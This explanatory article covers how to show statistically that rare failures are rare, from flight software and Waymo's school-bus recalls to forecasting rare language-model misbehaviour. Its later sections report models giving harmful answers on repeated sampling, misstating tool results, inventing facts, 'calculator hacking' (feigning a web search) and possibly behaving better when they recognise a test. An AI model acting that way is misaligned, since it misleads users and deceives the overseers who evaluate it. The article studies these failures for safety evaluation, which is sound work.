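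If the software failed during the test, the company would have to repair the fault, and one proposal was that the repaired software should then take the same test again. This rule ignores the failure, although it looks strict because it gives the software no credit for earlier successes. A system that only just misses the target has about a 1% chance of passing each time, so even if nobody ever repaired it, it would have an even chance of passing at least once in 69 attempts.

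Littlewood and Wright instead count all the demands so far, including the failure. The number of further failure-free demands they require depends on when the failure happened.

| First failure | Further clean demands required |
|---|---|
| 1st demand | 6,634 |
| 1,000th demand | 5,635 |
| 2,033rd demand | 4,602 |
| 4,602nd demand | 2,033 |

An early failure suggests that the developers did poor work or that the problem is hard, so the next test is longer. If the failure comes late, the long run without failures before it still counts as some evidence of reliability. The method does not count the repair as an improvement, but it does assume that the repair did not introduce a worse fault.

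### Flight software

Testing takes impractically long when a software failure could bring down an aircraft and nothing else would prevent the crash. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so engineers would have to run it for about that long to see one failure. This would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli say that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

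Even 10 billion hours is optimistic. By the rule of three, a claim at 95% confidence needs 30 billion hours without a failure, which would take 10,000 copies about 340 years. Using many copies also requires assuming that short runs are evidence about longer ones. Daniels and Tudor point out that a million copies running for an hour each do not show that the software can run for two hours.

Engineers might instead try to extrapolate. They would repeatedly find a fault, remove it and measure how much less often the program fails, then predict how reliable it will be after further repairs. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. The flight software would need a chance of about 3 in 10¹⁵. If the trend continued to that level, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults.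 Each fault causes fewer failures than the one before, so it is harder to find, and the last would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

### How many miles driverless cars need

Car crashes are more common than such aircraft failures, but fatal ones are still rare per mile. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. It used American figures for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

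| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events, so the rate is at most the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

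The first row uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by 1.09 per 100 million miles to give about 275 million miles. The figures in the last row give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The fleet would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

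Companies released the cars anyway, and the cars have since accumulated miles much faster than Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet could. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, and the company gives 271.3 million through June. That is about 50 million miles in three months, more than the imaginary fleet would cover in two years. By late October, the head of Waymo's parent company had put the total above 300 million, according to the Chinese news report *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (观点新媒体, 2026).

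The evidence is now strong for the more common events. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. IIHS, an American road-safety institute, provides independent support from an earlier stage. Its study *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 81% fewer injury crashes. It also finds a slightly higher overall crash rate than for humans in Austin, where the sample was small.

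Waymo's record to June could not establish by itself that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its figures imply about three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, compared with about 58 for human drivers. If none of the three was fatal, the 95% upper bound is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If all three were, it is 2.9. Neither bound is below the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers, though that figure covers all American roads, including motorways, and the right benchmark for city streets may be different.

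At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion miles. But the largest numbers in the table apply to cars that are about as dangerous as human drivers or only 20% safer, and a larger improvement takes fewer miles to detect. Suppose the true rate of fatal crashes is 80% below 1.09 per 100 million miles, similar to the improvement Waymo reports for injuries. The cars would then have an 87% chance of having no more than two fatal crashes in about 580 million miles, which would be few enough to show that their rate is below 1.09. At its current pace, Waymo will reach that distance in about a year and a half.

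Strictly, though, the miles come from more than one system. Daniels and Tudor hold that any change to the software restarts the count unless someone can justify carrying the old data over. A company that fixes its cars' software, as Waymo set out to do after the floods, will find it hard to log hundreds of millions of miles on one version.

A record is also evidence only about the company that earned it. On 2 December 2026, Tesla said its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that it was unclear whether the total included miles with a human supervisor. Even if all the miles were driverless and nobody died, the upper bound on the death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the rate for human drivers.

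### Counting more common events

*Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018), a RAND report that Uber's self-driving group requested, recommends "leading measures" such as traffic violations and occasions when a person has to take over. These events happen often enough to allow comparisons over far fewer miles.

The comparison is useful only if the common events rise and fall with the rare ones. Waymo's own figures give some reason for caution. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Someone who had measured only the intersection crashes would have been far too optimistic about the rear-end ones. A low rate of traffic violations is likewise some evidence about deaths, but nobody can say how strong that evidence is until there have been enough deaths to check.

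### Adding evidence about the design

Butler and Finelli's result applies to people who judge software only by running it. Engineers usually have other evidence too. They may have reviewed the design or proved mathematically that part of the program meets its specification. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines such evidence with a clean record while assuming as little as possible beyond that. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo published a version in 2013, and Ladkin and Littlewood describe its predictions as "more practical, but conservative".

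Suppose the evidence from design justifies 90% confidence that the invoice agent's software has no relevant fault. If there is a fault, nobody knows how often it causes a surprise, so the method uses whichever rate gives the worst forecast. This is not a very high rate, because the clean record has nearly ruled that out. It is not a very low rate either, because such a fault would probably cause no trouble in future. If the agent has completed 1,000 clean tasks and has another 1,000 to do, the worst rate is about 0.7 surprises per 1,000 tasks. At that rate, the chance of 1,000 clean tasks is 48.7%, and the chance of 2,000 is 23.7%. The chance that the next 1,000 tasks will be clean is therefore at least

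(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.237) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487) ≈ 0.974

With the record alone and no idea of the rate, the manager could claim only 50%. The next table gives the result for other starting points and applies to a record of any length, as long as future use is no longer than the record.

| Confidence that there is no fault | Lowest chance of a clean future without a record | With a clean record of equal length |
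|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.4% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.7% |

When the engineers are already fairly confident, a clean record removes about three-quarters of the remaining doubt. It gives less assurance about a longer run of future tasks. For the next 10,000 tasks, the 97.4% falls to about 93%.

The starting figure is hard to justify. Even a proof depends on its assumptions, and the specification that the program meets may be wrong. Someone who starts from 99% without good reason has assumed most of the conclusion. People with no other evidence have the opposite problem. Under the worst-case assumption, they can claim nothing from a clean record of any length, as the first row of the table shows.

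Another kind of design evidence is redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Engineers could test each program to that standard in a few hundred thousand hours. Butler and Finelli reject the assumption of independence, and a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson supports them. Daniels and Tudor recount that the programs were individually very reliable, but that several failed on the same test much more often than independence would predict. A later analysis of the data estimated that a majority vote among three versions was five to nine times as reliable as a single version. That gain is worthwhile but tiny compared with the factor of 100,000 in the example.

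### Testing faster than use

Time is less of an obstacle for systems that have to act only occasionally, because the demands on them can be simulated. If a reactor needed an emergency shutdown once a year, 4,603 real demands would take 4,603 years, but simulating that many at ten minutes each takes about a month. The simulator must produce the right mix of emergencies, and someone must be able to tell whether the software handled each one correctly. In the case Littlewood and Wright describe, the people involved accepted that both conditions were met.

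Butler and Finelli calculated how much this helps with their one-in-a-billion target if each test takes a tenth of a second.

| How often the system receives an input | Expected time to find one failure |
|---|---|
| Ten times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They consider these times optimistic, because a program that runs rarely will often do more work per run, and checking its answer can take longer than producing it. An engineer also cannot choose which row applies. A digital flight-control system needs at least about ten inputs a second, which puts it in the first row.

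## When a good record misleads

A long record with few surprises can be accurate and still mislead. An overall rate may hide one situation in which the system often fails. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have over the same distance, yet its cars kept driving past stopped school buses. A record may also belong to software that the developer has since replaced, or leave out surprises that nobody noticed.

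### Waymo and the school buses

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop arm while children get on or off, and other traffic generally has to wait. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta towards a stopped bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. The US road-safety agency NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

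*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

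Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It believed its cars now handled stopped buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district complained of five more violations after 5 November, though some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school. Waymo disagreed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 10 December, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the new software by then. But the district's count of violations kept rising, and School Transportation News put it at 24 by mid-January 2026.

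On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked. NHTSA says "a majority of the incidents" it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to the Reuters story *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). Reuters also reports that in one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

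Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes this statement and reports that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if the fix helped, because the period after it was longer. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the 8 weeks before a fix and 15 in the 24 weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the weekly rate fell by half. Waymo's cars were also driving more, about four million miles a week by the spring of 2026, up from two million in October 2025. NHTSA's finding does show that the fix did not end the problem.

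At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The US accident investigation board, the NTSB, gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so Waymo may well be right that its cars handle school buses better than human drivers do, but human drivers are a low standard in this case.

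### Overall rates and rates in one situation

When Waymo announced the recall, it also said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). The table shows the company's latest crash figures alongside the school-bus record.

| | Crashes | Stopped school buses |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 271.3 million miles, through June 2026 | From September 2025, with NHTSA's review still open |
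| Result | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths | 24 violations in Austin by mid-January 2026, and most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the fix |
| Harm | The crashes that did happen | No collisions up to the recall |
| Who counted | Waymo | NHTSA, the Austin school district and Waymo |

Both records can be correct, because a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash figures. Stopped school buses are also such a small part of city driving that even frequent mistakes around them would hardly change an overall rate. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the original fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. The fleet drove about 14 million miles in that time, or about 1.2 million miles per citation.

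An autonomous system can have a low overall error rate but a much higher one in rare situations. For example, a hypothetical car might meet a stopped school bus once in 2,000 trips and wrongly pass one bus in 20. It would make this mistake only once in 40,000 trips, which looks excellent. In a test of 10,000 trips, it would meet about five buses and have a 77% chance of passing none of them.

The rate of one in 40,000 is a poor measure of the risk to a child who rides the bus. Suppose the bus makes 30 stops a day for 180 school days and meets one of these cars at one stop in 100. It would meet 54 of them in a year, and two or three of them would drive past while children were getting on or off.

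Under the rule of three, the company could show with 95% confidence that its car passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000 if the car encountered 3,000 of them without passing any. That would take six million trips in ordinary driving, so sending the car to places where buses stop would be much quicker.

An investigator cannot calculate the rate of violations per stopped school bus from the number of violations alone. NHTSA therefore asked Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus.

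### Errors shared by a whole fleet

A human driver who doesn't know the school-bus law endangers the children on their own route. Waymo, however, estimated that all 3,067 vehicles it recalled had the same school-bus fault, because they all ran the same software.

Shared software helps testing because every car adds evidence about the same program. This works well for faults that show up on separate ordinary trips, but badly for events that affect a whole city at once, because the cars on the road all meet the same event and their trips are not independent tests of how the fleet copes. In the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, for example, so many Waymo cars sent requests for help with dark traffic lights that the requests piled up.

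Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 trips a day for 300 days without a failure. If the three million trips were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be one in a million trips. But a citywide event could strand many cars at once, and the fleet has had only 300 days on which one could have happened, so the bound for such events is about 1% of days. If one happened on 1% of days and stranded 500 cars each time, the fleet would average five failures a day, or one in 2,000 trips, which is 500 times the bound calculated by treating trips as independent.

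### Updates and old miles

Waymo's software passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and the release that exposed the school-bus fault came the following month. Those miles were no evidence about the new behaviour, even though the feature that made cars give way to buses was already in the software. Waymo says the predictions that this feature relied on had changed, so an engineer who checked the feature by itself could easily have missed the problem.

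The release was in wide use for about seven weeks before Waymo began to replace it, long enough to drive roughly 14 million miles. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, that is more than the 3.9 million injury-free miles needed for a claim about injuries, but far less than the 275 million miles without a death needed for a claim about deaths. Even at four million miles a week, a company would have to use the same version for more than 15 months to reach 275 million.

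To estimate the chance that the next update will introduce a serious fault, one should count past updates rather than miles. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 50 updates will. Twenty updates without a serious new fault show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance per update is below about 14%.

Miles driven before an update are still some evidence about the new version, since most of the program usually stays the same. Companies also test a new version in simulation and can install it on a few cars first. But a small trial helps less with rare situations. If 30 of the cars in the example each make 20 trips a day, it will take 67 days on average for one of them to pass a stopped bus, and by then the company may have installed the update on every car.

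### Surprises that nobody logged

Waymo found its first known school-bus error through its own monitoring, and the error led to no citation. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from a media report. When the agency opened its investigation, it judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, given how many miles the cars had driven.

The Austin bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm. A district without such cameras would probably report fewer violations even if the cars behaved no better. Published counts also disagree. In November 2026, Reuters gave 19 violations for Austin and six for Atlanta, although Austin had reported 24 by mid-January and Education Week (2026) had put Atlanta's total at nine. Waymo's months without a citation are weaker evidence than months without a violation would be, because a citation requires somebody to record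 the car and issue a ticket. Those months also include the summer holidays.

The rule of three can allow for missed surprises. If observers notice a share d of them, a record of n tasks with no observed surprise gives a 95% upper bound of about

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

With 1,000 tasks, the bound rises from 0.3% to 3% if observers notice only one surprise in ten.

The value of d is hard to know, but it can be estimated by comparing two separate sources of reports. Suppose bus cameras record 20 violations, and a company's own monitoring finds 15. If 10 violations appear in both sets, the cameras caught two-thirds of those the company found, which suggests that their 20 violations are about two-thirds of a total of 30. The two sources together found 25, so both missed about 5. This estimate will be too low if both sources tend to miss the same violations, such as those in poor light. Test records of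 AI agents have an additional problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use.

A backup can also hide a fault. Suppose a car has two computers, either of which can drive it, and its designers assume that each fails once a year and takes five seconds to restart. If the failures are independent, both computers will be down together about once in three million years of continuous driving. If each actually fails every ten minutes, both will be down together about once every ten hours. The car could still drive all afternoon without its passengers noticing anything, and only someone who counted the restarts would know how dangerous the drive had been.

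### A heavy tail of rare events

Besides its recalls over school buses and flooded roads, Waymo recalled its software in 2026 because its cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. The NHTSA notice for this recall covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

Koopman and Widen have doubts about ISO 21448 because there may be a great many kinds of surprising event, each very rare. A distribution has a *heavy tail* when rare cases make up a large share of the total. If surprises are distributed like this, engineers can make the system handle every kind they see and still meet new kinds almost as often as before.

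Suppose that a car can have the following surprises.

| Group | Number of kinds | How often each kind occurs | Surprises per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10 | Once in 100,000 miles | 100 |
| Uncommon | 1,000 | Once in 100 million miles | 10 |
| Rare | 100,000 | Once in 10 billion miles | 10 |

Its engineers repair each kind perfectly the first time they see it. The next table gives the average rate of surprises that remains.

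| Miles driven | Surprises per million miles from then on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 120 |
| 1 million | 19.9 |
| 10 million | 19.0 |
| 100 million | 13.6 |
| 1 billion | 9.0 |

The first million miles remove 83% of the surprises, because the engineers almost certainly meet all ten common kinds. The next nine million miles remove only about 4% of what is left, and even after a billion miles, the engineers have seen only about a tenth of the rare kinds. A manager who saw only the early improvement might wrongly expect the remaining surprises to disappear just as quickly.

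Nobody knows whether the surprises of real driverless cars are distributed like this. Waymo's recalls fit Koopman and Widen's argument, but they would also fit a short list of problems that the company is steadily working through. The example also assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. Retraining a car to recognise one oddly shaped vehicle may help it with others, and a general rule such as slowing down when unsure may cover thousands of kinds. Many rare surprises may also be harmless, in which case a car could keep surprising its makers and still have an excellent crash record.

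### The Good–Turing estimate

Engineers can get some idea of the tail from the surprises they have already logged. The method, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a kind nobody has logged before:

chance of a new kind ≈ N₁/N

N is the number of surprises in the log, and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once.

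To see why this works, suppose the engineers remove each of the N surprises from the log in turn and check whether its kind still appears among the rest. It won't if that kind appeared only once, so N₁ of the surprises would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. As long as conditions stay the same, the next surprise should be new about N₁/N of the time.

Imagine two fleets that have each driven a million miles and logged 100 surprises.

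| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises logged | 100 | 100 |
| Different kinds | 8 | 70 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | 1 | 55 |
| Chance that the next surprise is of a new kind | 1% | 55% |
| Surprises per million miles if engineers repair every known kind | About 1 | About 55 |

Both fleets have the same rate of surprises, but A's engineers can expect to remove nearly all of theirs by fixing the kinds they already know about. B's engineers can expect to remove fewer than half this way, so they should put more effort into general precautions.

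In the heavy-tail example, the manager could have foreseen the problem from the estimate. If the engineers log surprises for the first million miles without repairing anything, they will record about 120, including about 20 that are each the only one of their kind. The estimate is 20/120, or 17%, so repairing every known kind should leave about 20 surprises per million miles, as the table shows.

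The method needs a log from a period when the engineers were not making repairs. If they repair each kind as soon as it appears, no kind appears twice and N₁/N is 100%. In that case, they can count how often new kinds appear instead.

The estimate also depends on how people sort the surprises. One analyst might log "flooded road", while another logs "flooded road at night" and "flooded underpass" separately. The second will have more kinds that appear only once, and so a higher estimate. If no kind appears exactly once, the formula gives zero, which is too optimistic for a short log. The formula also doesn't measure severity, so a fleet with a 1% chance that its next surprise is new may still have a fatal one ahead.

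### Counting surprises under UL 4600

UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous vehicles, includes counts like these in a company's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. The company has to track *safety performance indicators*, measurements that test whether the argument's assumptions hold on the road. The table gives examples, some invented.

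| What the company counts | Example | Assumption that the count tests |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses and traffic violations | How many of the stopped buses it meets a car passes | The car obeys the law in each situation |
| Faults | One data packet in ten goes missing, when designers expected one in a million | Faults are as rare as the designers calculated |
| Doubtful recognition | The software labels an object a bicycle one moment and a pedestrian the next | The training data cover what is on the road |
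| Use of fallbacks | How often a car makes an emergency stop, and how often the stop works | The fallback is rarely needed and reliable |

An error in one of these assumptions can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose a car needs its fallback once every 10,000 miles. If the fallback works 99% of the time, it fails once every million miles. If it works only 90% of the time, it fails once every 100,000 miles, ten times as often.

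Koopman uses "surprise", as a measure under UL 4600, to mean a gap in what the designers knew, such as an object or local custom they had never considered. An operator or passer-by might use the word more broadly. An ordinary programming mistake doesn't count, because the designers knew what the program was supposed to do. Someone has to investigate each odd event before counting it, since a raw total of safety-driver takeovers would mix surprises with programming mistakes.

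The company then tracks how often surprises occur. If they come every hour in testing, they will probably come about as often after release. A rise after release may mean that an update has made the software worse, or that the streets have changed. For instance, a car might start recording "pedestrians" who go from standing still to 20 miles an hour in a few seconds. Most likely, someone has started renting out electric scooters in the city. The engineers can learn this from the failed predictions before the car hits anyone.

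Counting violations helped Waymo find its school-bus fault. Its engineers noticed that the cars were passing stopped buses more often and traced the cause in October 2025, within about six weeks of the first known event. The cars stayed on the road during that time, and the company did not begin installing the fix until 5 November.

A count of surprises can also fall because people are reviewing less. If a company has reviewers watch a tenth of its cars' video one month and a hundredth the next, they will probably find far fewer surprises even if the cars have not improved. A company that reports a fall should also report how much driving it reviewed.

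## Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A company might test a new language model on a million prompts and then release it to people who send it billions. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes the model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. In this example, from Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), the test would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred. A test without failures doesn't rule out a much higher rate. By the rule of three, a million prompts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost three in a million, or almost 30,000 failures in ten billion prompts.

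Makers of driverless cars face the same gap, but language models are easier to test repeatedly under identical conditions. A researcher can give a model the same query 10,000 times, which isn't possible with a car at a real crossing because the traffic changes.

Repeating a query can reveal failures that a single answer would miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most probable next word. When it instead picked words at random according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

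Researchers have tried three ways to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test. They extrapolate from the riskiest test queries, replay real conversations through the new model, or deliberately make failures more common and then correct the estimate for the increase.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the AI company Anthropic, measures each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. A query that the model has just answered safely may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the researchers forecast how high the top probabilities will be among a larger number of queries.

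They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, which rises with p:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to queries too rare for the test to include. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same fraction.

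For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and the tenth riskiest has one in a million. The tenth riskiest is about as risky as the worst query in a typical test of 100. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 therefore changes the base-10 logarithm of the highest elicitation probability from about −6 to −4, two-thirds of its previous value. The forecast multiplies the logarithm by two-thirds again for each further tenfold increase in queries.

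| Number of queries | Logarithm of the highest elicitation probability | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | About 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | About 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | About 1 in 15 (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most of the tests, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful instructions, which they could calculate directly from the model's word probabilities.

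When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. For the average to be that high, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

The researchers compared this with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The simpler method's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, versus 34% for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers a false sense of security.

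The total risk can be high even if no single query is very risky. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the total risk from the whole range of elicitation probabilities.

Their method assumes that people will send the same mix of queries after release as in the test. They did not study what happens when the mix changes, as it may when attackers adapt to a model. Their largest simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test.

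Even if the mix of queries stays the same, a small test can miss a rare kind. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

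One explanation for forecast errors is that some kinds of prompt are common enough to appear in use but too rare to appear in the test. The line fitted to the test results then describes only the kinds that did appear. Fitting a better curve may not help, because a model's responses to common prompts may carry little information about its responses to rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, use the test to forecast the worst behaviour in the deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60.

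A model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. The researchers' main method has a safeguard that blocks any training signal that would raise a prompt's risk, and with it the model also became far less likely to reveal the password. When they trained the model without the safeguard and with a fixed split, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. They have tried this only on models much smaller than the leading ones, and mostly on artificial tasks.

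### Replaying past conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often a new model will misbehave by using real conversations between users and an older model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next response. Another model then checks that response for various kinds of misbehaviour. If it finds hateful content in 20 out of 100,000 responses, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

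The 2026 study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about having used a tool. For GPT-5.4, the team froze the forecasts before any of them had seen the production data. They registered a first set before the model's release, then improved the method and registered a second set afterwards. They analysed the earlier models only in retrospect.

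Before releasing a model, a developer will want to know whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Across the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, including all four for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, correctly predicted seven. Three of its six misses were for extremist content. The prompts never elicited such content from any of the models, so the test gave no prediction.

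Replay also gives a rate that people can compare with the observed rate. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much more accurate than others, as these rates per 100,000 responses show.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
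|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay was about as accurate overall as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average error on the team's chosen measure was no lower. Many of the rates had hardly changed, which favours a forecast of no change. Of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer for eight. But a developer cannot use replay only for the rates that will change, because nobody knows before release which ones those are.

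The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was a drop to less than a sixth of GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate rose to more than three times GPT-5.2's.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any errors caused by a change in users' messages should then have disappeared. The largest errors mostly remained, so they came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real service. The team estimates that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main difference.

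AI agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and other things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. In one study, another model instead imitated the responses of the agent's tools, with access to a copy of the code from the time and a database of past tool responses. A third model then tried to tell the imitation from the real record. It chose the imitation as real 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% before the imitating model had this extra information.

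Researchers outside OpenAI cannot see ChatGPT users' private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

### Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour

Replaying conversations can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody has thought to count. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

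For GPT-5.4, researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at a rate of about one in 35,000 responses or higher. Their search of production conversations found no new kind at all, so the prediction held.

The threshold depends on the sample size and on how good the search is. The team assumed that the search would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. In a sample of 700,000, a behaviour at the threshold would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten new kinds of behaviour above the threshold, the chance of missing any of them is therefore at most 5%.

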